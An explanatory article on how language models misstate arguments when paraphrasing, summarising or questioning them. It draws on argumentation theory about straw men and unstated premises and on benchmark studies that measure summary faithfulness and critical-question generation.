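# How reliably language models restate people's arguments: straw men, invented premises and words put in a speaker's mouth

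## What it means to misstate someone's argument

People use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarise, explain and criticise what others have said or written. These tasks all involve restating someone's argument in new words. Sometimes the model credits a person with a claim, reason, motive or quotation that the person never supplied, and a reader who has not seen the original cannot tell. This is called misattribution, which means saying or implying that a speaker holds or said something that the speaker's own words do not support. "Speaker" includes writers, and the "source text" is the speaker's own words plus any context a reader needs to understand them.

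In logic, an argument is a claim, called the conclusion, together with the reasons for it, called premises. Suppose a speaker on a committee that approves medicines says, "We should wait for the second trial before approving this drug, because the first enrolled only 120 people." The conclusion is that the committee should wait, and the premise is that the first trial enrolled only 120 people. That premise is not enough to establish the conclusion, since someone could accept the figure, think 120 was plenty, and vote to approve the drug today. The argument also needs a premise that the speaker leaves listeners to supply, roughly that 120 people are too few to base an approval on. Logicians call this an unstated premise, and an argument that relies on one an enthymeme. Often several different premises could complete an argument, and choosing fairly among them requires separate rules.

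A paraphrase restates the source text in other words, and a summary is a paraphrase that is shorter than the source. This paraphrase of the remark uses mostly new words but is fair because it keeps the same argument: "The speaker wants to hold off approval until the results of the second trial are in, since the first had only 120 participants."

### How a language model writes a paraphrase

A language model writes one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. It computes which fragment is likely to come next from the user's instruction, the source text and what it has written so far, using billions of numerical settings fixed by earlier training on a huge body of other text. Every sentence of a paraphrase therefore draws on both the source text and the training, and nothing in the sentence shows which claims came from which. This may matter little when the speaker is an obscure committee member.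 For a famous economist, the training text probably includes years of other people's descriptions of the economist's views, and a claim from those descriptions looks just like one from the article the user pasted in.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked for traces of this difference in nine open models. They gave each model Wikipedia passages, half of them old enough to have been in its training data and half too recent, and tried to tell the two groups apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, standard measures of how predictable a passage is to the model scored between 0.55 and 0.60. Comparing the model's internal states with and without the passage scored between 0.71 and 0.95, and features taken from the model's output added almost nothing to that. Even the internal comparison only shows whether a passage was probably in the training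 data. It cannot certify where a given sentence came from. A single sentence may in any case mix the two: *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026)

 cites research in which trained and supplied knowledge coexist inside a model as overlapping signals.

An obvious remedy is to ask the model where a claim came from, but it is unclear how reliable the answer would be. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a one-sentence document and simple factual questions, then asked whether each answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Removing or replacing the document after the model had answered never changed this reply. The reply changed every time the researchers copied in the stored internal state from another run, in which the model had given the same answer from the other source. The replies evidently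 depended on some trace of how the model had answered. The experiment used short facts and kept only runs that began with the expected reply, so it does not establish how accurate such reports are in general. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), six models were near-perfect at recognising content they had generated themselves when the task made few demands on memory, but they lost that advantage after a delay in the conversation. A model that confuses its own content with the user's may present its own invention as something the user supplied.

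### Degrees of support

Philosophers of argument judge an attribution by the speaker's commitments, meaning the claims to which others can fairly hold the speaker, given what the speaker said. Douglas Walton, in *The straw man fallacy* (1996), takes the idea from the logician Charles Hamblin, who pictured a running list of the propositions that each person in a discussion has taken on. The list records what people have said and what follows from it, and their private beliefs do not enter into it. A reader can therefore check an attribution against the source text without guessing at anyone's state of mind. The support that a text gives to a claim comes in degrees:

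| Degree of support | Meaning | Example from the drug-trial remark |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | The speaker says it, in these or equivalent words | The first trial enrolled only 120 people |
| Entailed | It must be true if what the speaker said is true | The first trial enrolled fewer than 200 people |
| Implied in context | The speaker conveys it without stating it | 120 people are too few to justify approval |
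| Merely compatible | The speaker's words leave it open | The drug has dangerous side effects |
| Contradicted | It cannot be true if what the speaker said is true | The committee should approve the drug before the second trial |

We can tell whether a claim is entailed or only implied by checking whether the speaker could take it back. Walton and Macagno (2019), in *Diagnosing Misattribution of Commitments*, point out that a speaker cannot deny an entailment without self-contradiction but can withdraw an implicature, which is something conveyed in context without being stated. The committee member could add, "I don't mean that 120 is too few in itself; the second trial reports on Friday and I would like to see both." That may surprise the listeners, but it doesn't contradict the original statement, whereas adding that the first trial enrolled 5,000 people would. Walton and Macagno concede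 that the distinction blurs in practice, because context can make an implicature very hard to take back.

A listener can infer things that a speaker did not imply. An unstated claim becomes a speaker's commitment only if its relevance to the conversation is obvious to everyone taking part. Walton and Macagno borrow an example in which a professor tells a philosophy student that Carl Hempel lived on Lake Lane in Princeton. The professor is plainly telling the student where a famous philosopher lived. The student may know that Hempel once belonged to the Vienna Circle and infer that a former member of the Circle lived on Lake Lane, but the professor was not making that point.

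*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents a stricter version of such a scale for checking machine-written summaries. A document supports a summary sentence if it entails that sentence. The support is explicit when every event, relation or state in the sentence has an equivalent in the document, and implicit otherwise. The document contradicts the sentence if it entails the sentence's negation. If the document entails neither, the sentence is labeled "out-dependent" when the document and outside knowledge together entail it, and "fabricated" when they do not. Sentences that would get different labels on different readings are labeled "ambiguous". "The speaker expects to approve the drug after the second trial" might be labeled this way, because "before approving" may mean that approval is coming or only that a condition must be met first.

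Two graduate students applied the labels to 2,044 summary sentences. They labeled 61% as explicitly supported, 13% as implicitly supported, and 9% as dependent on outside knowledge. About 15% were fabricated or contradictory. That rate ranged from 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 32% for the small model Qwen3-8B, with GPT-5 at 6%. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

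The out-dependent sentences deserve more suspicion in an attribution than in an ordinary summary. In one example from Ding and colleagues, a news story describes the golfer Jack Nicklaus collecting his sixth green jacket, and the summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Outside knowledge makes that correct, and the addition is harmless. But suppose a model writes, "The speaker points out that the first trial was much smaller than most late-stage trials," when the speaker never made that comparison. The attribution is false even if the claim about drug trials is true.

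Walton says that anyone judging an absent speaker should apply the principle of charity, which means choosing the most reasonable reading the text allows. In live argument, Oswald and Lewiński (2014), in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, let an opponent choose an uncharitable reading as long as it is plausible in context, although they hold that some settings call for more charity than others. Walton's rule seems to fit better when a model paraphrases someone for a third party, since the speaker is usually not there to object.

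### Kinds of error

The paraphrase "The speaker says that no committee should ever approve a drug on the strength of one trial" overgeneralises, because it turns a remark about one drug and one small trial into a rule for all drugs and all trials. A paraphrase can also make a claim stronger without making it broader, as in "The speaker says that the first trial was worthless." Walton connects such errors with an old fallacy, *secundum quid*, which means ignoring the qualifications on a general statement. He thinks critics are especially tempted to do this when they fill in an opponent's unstated premise, because they can so easily turn "things of this kind are generally like that" into "all things of this kind are like that, without exception". A paraphrase can also understate what someone said. In one exchange that Walton and Macagno discuss, a person cites "a number of scientific studies"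 against a government's policies, and the critic scoffs at the argument as if it rested on just one.

An invented premise is an unstated premise that a paraphrase assigns to a speaker who doesn't hold it and whose argument doesn't need it. An example is "The speaker wants to wait because small trials usually miss dangerous side effects", if the committee member has no such view. This is hard to spot because it sounds like something a cautious committee member would think. But the original argument needs only the premise that 120 people are too few, and the speaker's worry may have been that the drug does not work.

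A paraphrase can also keep the premise and change the conclusion: "The speaker thinks the committee should reject the drug, because the first trial enrolled only 120 people." The speaker had argued only for a delay. A textbook case that Walton and Macagno take from James Freeman has the same structure. A citizen proposes banning radio and television advertising for beer and wine because it encourages teenagers to drink. An industry representative replies that nobody can get people to give up drinking, which they have done for thousands of years. The citizen had not proposed that people give up drinking. Walton and Macagno add that the reply still contains a relevant point, because if nobody can get people to stop drinking, nobody can get teenagers to stop either.

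"The speaker is stalling to protect a rival manufacturer" assigns the speaker a motive. The remark about the trial gives no evidence of one, and a motive would not affect whether 120 participants are enough. A single verb can imply a motive, as when "stalling" replaces "waiting". This kind of error can become a personal attack. In Walton's example, George argues for letting private companies compete with the post office, and Bob answers that George is a communist. Bob's answer identifies a real tension if George has a record of arguing against private enterprise, but it misstates George's position if he was never a communist.

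A restatement can also give the right claim to the wrong speaker. In "The manufacturer wants to wait for the second trial, because the first enrolled only 120 people," everything is accurate except the name. The logician Augustus De Morgan described a subtler version involving groups in 1847, in a passage that Walton quotes. A critic takes one premise from some members of a party and another premise from others, then attributes the resulting conclusion to the whole party. For example, one committee member might think the first trial was too small but be willing to let the company run another, while a colleague thinks an undersized trial should end an application but considers 120 people enough. A summary that combines the two views could report that the committee wants to end the application, when neither member does.

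The last kind of error is an invented or altered quotation. "The speaker said, 'A trial of 120 people proves nothing'" is an invention. "The speaker said, 'We should wait for the second trial, because the first failed'" alters real words. Both are more serious than a loose paraphrase with the same content, because readers take words in quotation marks to be the speaker's own. Walton and Macagno (2011), in *Quotations and Presumptions*, describe quotations as reminders of past commitments. When a quotation is false, the speaker has to disown something they never said.

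In a CNN interview in March 1999, Al Gore, then US vice-president, said, "I took the initiative in creating the Internet." Journalists and comedians turned this into a claim that he had invented it. Walton and Macagno find arguments for and against that reading. Someone who says that Franklin Roosevelt took the initiative in creating the atomic bomb does not mean that he built it, but saying that Theodore Roosevelt took the initiative in opening the arbitration court at The Hague does suggest that he opened it. They conclude that Gore's surrounding words, which were about his record in Congress, do not support the shortened version. Even if the sentence was ambiguous, people quoting it should have given their audience a reason for choosing that reading. Exact words can also mislead. A report that the speaker on the drug committee "talked about 'approving this drug'" quotes three words correctly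 but omits the point of the remark.

All these errors are easy to see when the source text is one sentence, but harder to see when it is a book. In 1961 the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper wrote in a review that, according to A. J. P. Taylor's book on the origins of the Second World War, western statesmen should have conceded all of Hitler's demands. Taylor answered with a table that set eleven statements from the review beside passages from the book. Trevor-Roper objected that a summary distils many passages and that no single quotation can test it. Walton and Macagno think this point is fair but the reply as a whole is weak. Their own procedure for settling such disputes puts the burden of proof on the person who made the attribution, which fails if that person cannot produce a passage to support it.

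### From misreport to straw man

Walton adopts three conditions for a straw man from the logicians Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair: one person attributes a position to another, the other person's real position is different, and the first person criticises the attributed position as though the other held it. A misreport meets only the first two. An example is "The speaker says that no committee should ever approve a drug on the strength of one trial." It becomes a straw man if the text goes on: "That rule would deny treatment to patients with rare diseases, so the speaker's case for waiting collapses." The criticism may be sound as an objection to that rule, but it doesn't address the speaker's actual remark, which was about 120 participants in one trial.

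Walton distinguishes misrepresenting a position from building a straw man, which also requires arguing against the distorted version. Someone who cites Einstein's theory of relativity as proof that morality is relative misrepresents Einstein but does not build a straw man, because they are citing him as support. By the same reasoning, a model that only summarises cannot produce a straw man by itself. It can still distort the position, and a user who trusts the summary and argues against it then unknowingly completes the straw man.

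Some related moves would pass a sentence-by-sentence check against the source text, or come from a wish to help. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) distinguishes the ordinary straw man from the "weak man", in which a critic accurately reports the weakest of several arguments, refutes it, and implies that this refutes the rest. In a "hollow man", the critic makes up a silly position and attributes it to a vague "some people". The paper adds the "iron man", an improved version of what somebody said. A model might write that the committee member "questions the statistical power of the first trial to detect rare adverse events". This is a better argument than the original, but the committee member didn't make it. The change can also be unfair to a third party. If a colleague had replied to the original remark that the regulator had asked for 120, that sensible answer now looks irrelevant.

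Textbook definitions differ on whether a straw man requires intent. In Patrick Hurley's definition, which Walton and Macagno quote, the arguer distorts an argument "for the purpose of more easily attacking it", which would rule out honest mistakes. Johnson and Blair mention no purpose in their three conditions, and Walton stresses how easily anyone can mistake another person's position. The looser definition suits language models better because it doesn't depend on whether a model can intend anything.

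Oswald and Lewiński argue that whether a speaker meant to mislead does not affect how the audience processes a fallacy. On their account, people tend to accept what they hear unless they have a reason to doubt it, mainly that the source seems untrustworthy or the message seems inconsistent. How often people notice a straw man is an empirical question. But a fluent paraphrase from a tool the reader already trusts gives the reader neither reason for doubt, so the reader credits the committee member with a view on rare diseases that the member never expressed.

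## When an unstated premise can fairly be attributed to a speaker

Suppose a friend says on the way to the beach, "I did not use sunscreen yesterday and I was fine, so you don't need it today." The friend gives two premises and a conclusion but does not explain why one person's experience yesterday should settle what another person needs today. Anyone who restates the argument in full has to supply that link, and their choice can make the friend sound like a reasonable person or a crank.

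### The formal definition

Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, define an enthymeme in the notation of formal logic. Let P be the set of premises that the speaker states and c the conclusion. The argument is an enthymeme if P does not entail c, written P ⊬ c. To complete it, a reader looks for a set of further claims, Δ, which entails c when combined with P:

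P ∪ Δ ⊢ c

In the sunscreen argument, P contains "I did not use sunscreen yesterday" and "I was fine", and c is "You don't need sunscreen today." Both premises could be true and the conclusion false, for instance if yesterday was overcast and today is not.

A set Δ closes the gap exactly when it entails the sentence "if P, then c", which logicians call the argument's associated conditional. Hitchcock, in *The Problem of Missing Premisses*, explains why. If someone could consistently accept Δ and reject the conditional, that person could also accept P and reject c, so the gap would still be open. The bare conditional is therefore the weakest claim that works, and every stronger claim works too. Even "if P, then c, and the moon is made of cheese" passes the test. The number of possible completions is infinite, and logic alone cannot pick out the one that the speaker holds. Three of them show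 how much can depend on the choice:

| Added premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Bare conditional: "If I did not use sunscreen yesterday and was fine, then you don't need it today" | The friend was fine yesterday, but you need sunscreen today |
| Modest premise: "Today's conditions are like yesterday's" | The sun is much stronger today |
| Strong premise: "Nobody ever needs sunscreen" | One person, on any day, who needed it |

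The modest premise entails the conclusion only on a generous reading. "Conditions" has to cover the listener's skin and hours outdoors as well as the weather, and "fine" has to mean that the friend didn't need sunscreen, rather than that no damage showed by evening. The strong premise, "Nobody ever needs sunscreen", entails the conclusion by itself, which makes the friend's story about yesterday redundant. It therefore fails the requirement of "preservation", which Burke (1985), in *Unstated Premises*, lists among the uncontroversial requirements on an added premise and which says that the premise should not cancel the contribution of those the speaker stated.

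Pastor and Oostdijk accept that entailment shows only that a reconstruction is complete, and that a complete reconstruction may still misread the text. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) contains an example of this risk. Someone argues that comment sections have not failed, because they add a lot to an article and the writer looks forward to reading them. The paper suggests, as a possible intermediate premise, that comment sections are a welcome distraction from the writer's work, but the quoted words do not mention work and the argument does not need it. The number of added premises can also be arbitrary. In *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, Feng and Hunter (2026) told the language model DeepSeek v3.2 whether a claim followed from a premise or contradicted it, and asked for either one intermediate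 step or six. The number of premises added to an argument depended on that request, not on what the person making the argument had in mind.

Unstated conclusions are easier to attribute fairly than unstated premises. In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, the philosopher Trudy Govier discusses an advertisement with the message that bigger burgers are better and that Burger King's are bigger. Adding that Burger King's burgers are better doesn't misrepresent the company, because that follows from the message. People can fairly be held to whatever their claims entail. Filling in a missing premise means working backwards from what someone said to a claim that would entail it, and people can't fairly be held to every such claim.

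### Deductive and defeasible readings

Deductivists hold that every good argument is deductively valid, meaning that its premises entail its conclusion. When the stated premises don't entail the conclusion, deductivists add others until they do. This is useful because any remaining doubt then concerns the truth of some premise, and a critic can examine the premises one at a time. But it requires adding premises to a great many arguments. When Hitchcock sampled real arguments, the conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in only 6% of those from scholarly books and 7.7% of those from callers to radio talk shows.

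Govier objects that every way of making an argument valid has a drawback. Adding the bare conditional achieves nothing, since judging whether it is true is the same as judging the original argument. It also starts a regress, which Lewis Carroll illustrated in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. In a simplified version, the tortoise accepts A and the bare conditional "if A, then Z", but will not conclude Z until Achilles writes down another premise, "if A, and if A then Z, then Z". When Achilles does, the tortoise asks for a longer premise of the same sort. At some point a reasoner has to follow a rule instead of adding it to the premises. Govier would therefore never count the bare conditional as a missing premise. Jacquette (1996), in *Charity and the Reiteration Problem for Enthymemes*, thinks a blanket ban goes too far, because some enthymemes use the bare conditional legitimately.

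A more general premise is at least informative, but it tends to claim more than the speaker did. Govier's example comes from Garrett Hardin, who argued in *Science* in 1970 that it would not be shocking to sterilise a woman after her twentieth child, and that the limit could therefore be lowered until it controlled the population. Govier considers this an outright fallacy. A critic could repair the argument by adding the premise that whatever is permissible in an extreme case is also permissible in a less extreme but socially significant one. But that premise is much easier to attack than Hardin's own inference, and Govier doubts that it is fair to hold even Hardin to it.

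Avoiding both the bare conditional and its generalisations leads to pedantry. Govier tried this on a short passage about Voltaire, in which the writers argue that common sense about matter has changed since his time. She added five premises, including the claim that common sense can be the same in two cases only if it arose at the same time in both, and still could not be sure the argument was valid.

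Deductive repairs add premises that are too strong because the repaired argument has to guarantee its conclusion. "Days like yesterday are usually safe" allows for exceptions, so it cannot guarantee that today is safe. Getting that guarantee means deleting "usually", and the friend then appears to hold a rule that a single sunburn would refute. In *Argument appraisal strategy*, Ennis (2001) observes that the universal generalisations people add to arguments are often false, which automatically makes the argument defective. His main example is from a murder trial in which he was a juror. A pathologist testified that the knife blow was of moderate force, because the knife went in only two and a half inches and left no marks on the victim's bones. Ennis thinks this was a very good argument, and it was the jury's main reason for finding that the prosecution had not proved murder. Adding that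 every blow with those two features is of moderate force would make the argument valid. But the pathologist never offered such a rule, and it could be false, since thick clothing might stop a hard blow.

The alternative is to treat many arguments as defeasible, meaning that their premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it, and new information can defeat them. On this reading, the friend is reasoning by analogy from one day to the next. If the listener checks the forecast and finds that today's sun is much stronger, the argument fails, but the friend may not have known about the forecast. On the deductive reading, the same forecast shows that the friend's argument rested on a false premise.

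A careful deductivist can avoid much of the excess. Hitchcock (1985), in *Enthymematic Arguments*, proposed generalising the associated conditional over the terms that occur more than once, as far as plausibility allows. In a later chapter, he illustrates this with the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is already legal. Generalising over every repeated term produces the principle that anything no more dangerous than another thing should have the same legal status. A critic could then object that driving a car is no more dangerous than cycling, which needs no licence. Hitchcock thinks this objection is unfair and restricts the premise to recreational drugs.

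In the sunscreen argument, the main repeated term is "sunscreen". Generalising over it gives "Whatever I did without yesterday, you can do without today", which a diabetic listener could refute by mentioning insulin. Context narrows the premise to sun protection. The method never produces "Nobody ever needs sunscreen", because nothing in it justifies extending a claim about two people and two days to everyone on every day.

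Pastor and Oostdijk combine the two approaches. They use entailment to check for missing steps, and they require the added conditional to fit an argumentation scheme, one of the common patterns of defeasible reasoning that Walton and others have catalogued. In one tweet, the writer argues that a vaccine was unproven because "Birx says it wasn't proven". This is an argument from someone in a position to know, so the missing premise is that Birx is in a position to know about vaccines. If the sunscreen remark is an argument from analogy, the missing premise is that today resembles yesterday. A critic who read it as an argument from an example to a general rule would add a much stronger premise, so choosing the scheme already involves interpretation.

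### Rules for choosing a premise

One proposed rule is to add the least that the argument needs. Burke points out that, for an argument from P to c, this always selects the bare conditional "if P, then c". So does a rule of choosing the most plausible premise, because every other premise that makes the argument valid entails the conditional, and a claim cannot be more plausible than something it is known to entail. Neither rule finds an informative premise, but together they suggest that the speaker can always be held to the conditional, and that attributing anything more needs evidence. Paglieri and Woods, in *Enthymemes* (2010), similarly give parsimony more weight than charity.

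The relevant evidence depends on the question. In a 1982 paper that Burke quotes, Ennis distinguishes "needed assumptions", which would make the argument a good one, from "used assumptions", the unstated reasons on which the person actually relied. Attributing a used assumption is a way of explaining what the person said, so the best candidate is the one that explains it best, given what we know about them and the situation. Burke adds another category, the propositions an inference depends on, which must be true for the inference to be justified. The friend's inference depends on the listener not taking a medicine that makes skin sensitive to sunlight. It is fair to say that the argument overlooks such medicines, but saying that the speaker assumes the listener takes none credits the friend with a thought that probably never occurred to them.

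The assumption a speaker actually used can be stronger than the one the argument needs. The philosopher Michael Scriven discusses an argument that seems to need only the premise that red-headed women are bad-tempered. He finds it slightly more plausible that the arguer believes this of all red-headed people, and Burke accepts that he may be right. The broader belief is more likely to be what the arguer had in mind, even though it is less likely to be true. Similarly, if the friend has insisted for years that sunscreen is a racket, "Nobody ever needs sunscreen" may best explain the remark after all. Those other statements would then be the evidence for attributing the premise, and a fair paraphrase would cite them.

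Paul Grice's account of implicature helps when a reader has only the remark. *What Is Implicit?* (Helgesson, 2002) repeats Grice's example of a driver who asks where to get petrol. A passer-by answers that there is a garage around the corner, implying that it is open and has petrol to sell. Grice proposed checking whether the speaker could take the suggestion back and whether it survives rephrasing, as an implicature that comes from the conversation should. Neither test is conclusive, and for Grice the real proof is an explanation of how the implicature arose.

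We can give such an account for the modest premise, that today is like yesterday. The friend's experience yesterday is relevant to the listener today only if the two days are alike, and this is still true if the friend instead says, "I went without any yesterday and didn't burn, so don't bother." The friend could add, "but I don't mean that today is anything like yesterday", without contradiction, but the listener would wonder why the friend had mentioned yesterday. The listener would not be puzzled if the friend added, "but I don't mean that nobody ever needs sunscreen", because nothing in the remark had suggested that nobody does.

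Context can also limit how general an unstated premise is. Hitchcock reports an argument that Ennis made to Scriven when the two were looking for Detroit airport. Ennis argued that they should turn right because the sign said "Chicago" to the right. Following signs to Chicago is generally a bad way to reach an airport in Detroit, but the argument was sensible because both men knew that they were on one motorway and trying to get onto another. If a summary reported only the sign and the conclusion, readers would have to supply an absurd premise.

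The principle of charity applies when several candidate premises remain. Govier would first look for those that fit the arguer's beliefs, intentions and commitments, and warns that strong charity ignores the possibility that people reason in odd or mistaken ways. In her dialogue *A Dialogic Exercise*, Charmides wants to know whether a conclusion is true and freely improves the argument for it, while Lysis wants to know how well this arguer's premises support the conclusion and stays close to what the arguer was likely to know and believe. A paraphrase reports what someone argued, so Lysis's approach suits it better. A paraphraser can still use charity to choose between readings that the words support equally well.

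### How an added premise becomes a straw man

When an argument has an unstated premise (an enthymeme), a critic can build a straw man without altering the speaker's words, by adding the wrong premise and attacking it. For example, the critic might say that the speaker thinks nobody ever needs sunscreen, and then mock that view. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023), a set of texts for testing how well people and models recognise fallacies, defines a version of this called the appeal to ridicule, in which one person claims P and a second person misrepresents P as something ridiculous, P′, then concludes that P is false. Pastor and Oostdijk cite a warning from Walton and his co-authors that an analyst using even the most sophisticated formal method can still be accused of building a straw man, because the analyst has to interpret what the arguer meant.

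The philosophers Robert Talisse, Scott Aikin and John Casey distinguish the weak man and the hollow man from the ordinary straw man, and both can arise here too. If the friend had also mentioned a forecast of heavy cloud, a critic who answered only the weaker point about yesterday would be attacking a weak man. A critic who said "Some people think the sun can't hurt them" would be setting up a hollow man.

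An iron man errs in the other direction, as in "The speaker points out that the ultraviolet index is low on both days." This credits the friend with a check the friend never made. A listener who trusts it may go out unprotected on a day when nobody has looked at the index. Govier equates this kind of strengthening, which many people now call steelmanning, with what she had earlier called strong charity. She notes two objections from critics, that it may distort the position and that it is arrogant to presume to know the best opposing argument. A model that offers a stronger version can avoid the misattribution by presenting the improvement as its own.

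### Whether there is a fact about which premise was meant

These rules may all seem to presuppose that a missing premise exists before a reader looks for it. Govier once suggested that missing premises exist only in the mind of the critic. She reasoned that to call an argument incomplete, we need an idea of what a complete one looks like, and we have no such idea that applies to all arguments. She compared this to looking at a couple with two small children and trying to say how many more would complete the family.

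Hitchcock reaches a similar conclusion by introspection. He once reasoned that a house would be easy to find because it was just off the main road, and was not aware of having left anything out. He was his own audience, so he could not have omitted a premise for someone else to supply. In his later chapter he concludes that in general no premise is missing, because the generalisation that links premises to conclusion is a rule that the reasoner follows. He accepts that context may still supply some real implicit premises. Levi (1995) argues that the problem arises because analysts insist on restating arguments as a list of premises and a conclusion, and so neglect important rhetorical features.

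Disagreement among careful readers gives these doubts some support. Helwe and colleagues give the slogan "Are you for America? Vote for me!" One reader takes it to imply that anyone who votes otherwise is against America, and another sees no such implication. Their test accepts more than one answer in such cases. Pastor and Oostdijk had at least three trained people read each of 1,482 tweets about Covid-19 and immigration. Agreement on whether a tweet had an unstated premise or conclusion was 0.516, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In an early practice round, three volunteers had scored 0.018. Agreement improved after the researchers required people to write out the whole argument and defined more narrowly which content counted. The final guidelines, described in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026),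 count unstated content only if it is controversial. They exclude anything that takes no stance, because it commits the author to nothing.

Govier later withdrew her sceptical suggestion. She now thinks that we need only an idea of completeness that suits the argument at hand, and that a gap the critic finds is real if the critic has correctly judged what kind of argument it is and how it should work. Those judgments can be wrong, so she distrusts anyone who says that an argument surely has a particular missing premise. Helgesson adds that what is implicit in a text cannot simply be up to each reader. If it were, nobody could validly criticise an argument, because its defender could always tell the critic to interpret it another way. When several readings are equally good, he says, we cannot choose between them, but we may not accept them all at once.

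Hitchcock's introspective argument is a stronger objection to the idea of a hidden premise than to attributing one, because people can be held to what they conveyed even if they weren't thinking of it at the time. In a passage that Burke quotes, the argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst say that what counts is what the listener can hold the speaker to, not what the speaker may privately think was left unexpressed. Burke disagrees because he thinks the aim is to find either the argument the person intended or the strongest one available. Oswald (2016), in *Commitment Attribution and the Reconstruction of Arguments*, uses the attribution of commitments to get clear criteria for identifying unexpressed premises. Judging by what the speaker can be held to suits a paraphrase, because readers can check it against the source text.

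So there may be no single correct premise behind the sunscreen remark, but some candidates are still wrong. Without further evidence about the friend, "Nobody ever needs sunscreen" makes the stated premises unnecessary and goes beyond anything the remark conveyed. The modest premise has better support, but "The speaker believes that today's conditions are like yesterday's" is still a claim about what the friend was thinking, which only the friend could confirm. A more cautious wording is "The argument works only if the sun is no more dangerous to the listener today than it was to the speaker yesterday," which can be true even if the friend never thought about it.

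## Tests in which models reconstruct or question an argument

In *Critical Questions Generation*, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024) counted how often two language models challenged claims that a speaker did not hold. They asked the models for critical questions, which are questions a listener might raise before accepting an argument. "Will the sun be any stronger today than it was yesterday?" is a good critical question about the sunscreen remark, because a yes would undermine the argument. "What makes you think nobody ever needs sunscreen?" is a bad one, because the friend never claimed that and would have to say so before answering.

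### A direct count of the error

The source texts were 21 contributions to live debates, ten from the 2016 US presidential campaign and eleven from the BBC programme *Moral Maze*. The models were Llama-2 and Zephyr, two small open models from 2023. A plain prompt asked for the critical questions that the arguments in a paragraph raised, and a longer prompt also explained what a critical question is. The researchers read all 495 questions and set aside those that were irrelevant to the text. These challenged a claim the speaker did not hold, introduced a new concept, or were so general that they would fit any argument.

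| Model and prompt | Questions | Challenged a claim not held | New concept | Too general | Other failure | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, plain | 74 | 15% (11) | 15% | 0% | 3% | 68% |
| Llama-2, plain | 135 | 11% (15) | 4% | 3% | 1% | 81% |
| Zephyr, with definition | 129 | 8% (10) | 13% | 33% | 16% | 29% |
| Llama-2, with definition | 157 | 6% (10) | 10% | 12% | 1% | 71% |

The definition roughly halved the rate of misattribution, but Zephyr's improvement disappears when vague and failed outputs are excluded. Of its 129 outputs, 43 were vague questions, such as "What assumptions is the argument making?", and 21 failed in other ways, many because they were not questions at all. Of the remaining 65, ten (15%) challenged a claim the speaker did not hold, the same share as under the plain prompt. Llama-2 did improve on this measure, from 12% to 7%.

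These counts are small, so even if every question were independent, Llama-2's underlying rate with the plain prompt could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 18%, and Zephyr's from 8% to 25%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the models wrote several questions about each speech and one confusing speech could cause several errors. The experiment shows that the error was common in two small models from 2023 when they read political debate, but not which of the two made it more often.

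A critical question can raise an unstated claim without attributing it to the speaker. One *Moral Maze* speaker argued that a certain form of capitalism had not generated enough surpluses, so money did not flow into industry. A model asked whether the speaker was implying that current forms of capitalism do better. The researchers accepted this question, which lets the speaker deny the implication. Asking "Why do you think current forms of capitalism do better?" would have attributed the claim to the speaker.

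### Larger benchmarks without a separate count

The same researchers then built a much larger test. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, collected 4,976 questions about 220 texts, which included online comments on airline rules as well as political debates. Some of the questions came from standard templates and others from the model Llama-3-70B. Journalists and fact-checkers labeled each question as useful, unhelpful or invalid. An unhelpful question is a legitimate one that is unlikely to weaken the argument. For an invalid question, the annotators had to choose one of five reasons:

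- its reasoning is wrong
- it has nothing to do with the text
- it introduces concepts that the text does not contain
- it is general enough to fit any text
- it does not criticise any argument in the text

Misattribution belongs under the first reason. The corresponding item in the researchers' instructions for model graders is a question that criticises an argument the speaker wasn't making. The paper gives only the total for all five reasons, 16% of the questions, so misattributions must be rarer than that in this collection, but the published tables do not show by how much. Annotators agreed moderately on the three labels, with a chance-corrected score of 0.54.

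Eleven models then wrote three questions about each of 34 texts. Software gave each new question the label of the most similar question in the collection, and a model's score was the percentage of its questions labelled useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest with 57%, averaged over three ways of matching the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o both scored 54%, and a small DeepSeek model came last with 42%. In all four model families tested in two sizes, the larger model did better. These scores do not separate misattributions from other failures, including questions that resembled nothing in the collection. The test's public scoreboard, HiTZ's *Critical Questions Generation Leaderboard*, also counts a question without a match as invalid, so an original question and a misattributed one both score zero.

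The models' use of templates may partly explain the misattributions. Half of the questions from the two Qwen2.5 models followed one of two templates, one of them for asking what evidence the speaker provides for a particular claim. Any question in that form attributes the claim to the speaker, even if the speaker never made it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet relied on a similar template but chose the claims better.

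A question can also misstate a position by assuming something the speaker didn't say. In one of the 2016 debates, Donald Trump denied having supported the Iraq war, blamed the mainstream media for the story and called the mainstream media the best person in his opponent's campaign. A model generated a question requesting examples of how the mainstream media had influenced this "best person". The question treated a jibe about biased reporting as a remark about a member of the campaign staff. A second model, used as a grader, accepted the question as useful.

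*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 13 teams generated critical questions about the same 34 texts. People graded the questions that the software could not match. Of the winning team's questions, 68% were useful. The team's best run used GPT-4o twice, first to write eight candidate questions and then to pick three. Another team found that models tended to fail on long speeches that covered several topics and on emotionally charged ones.

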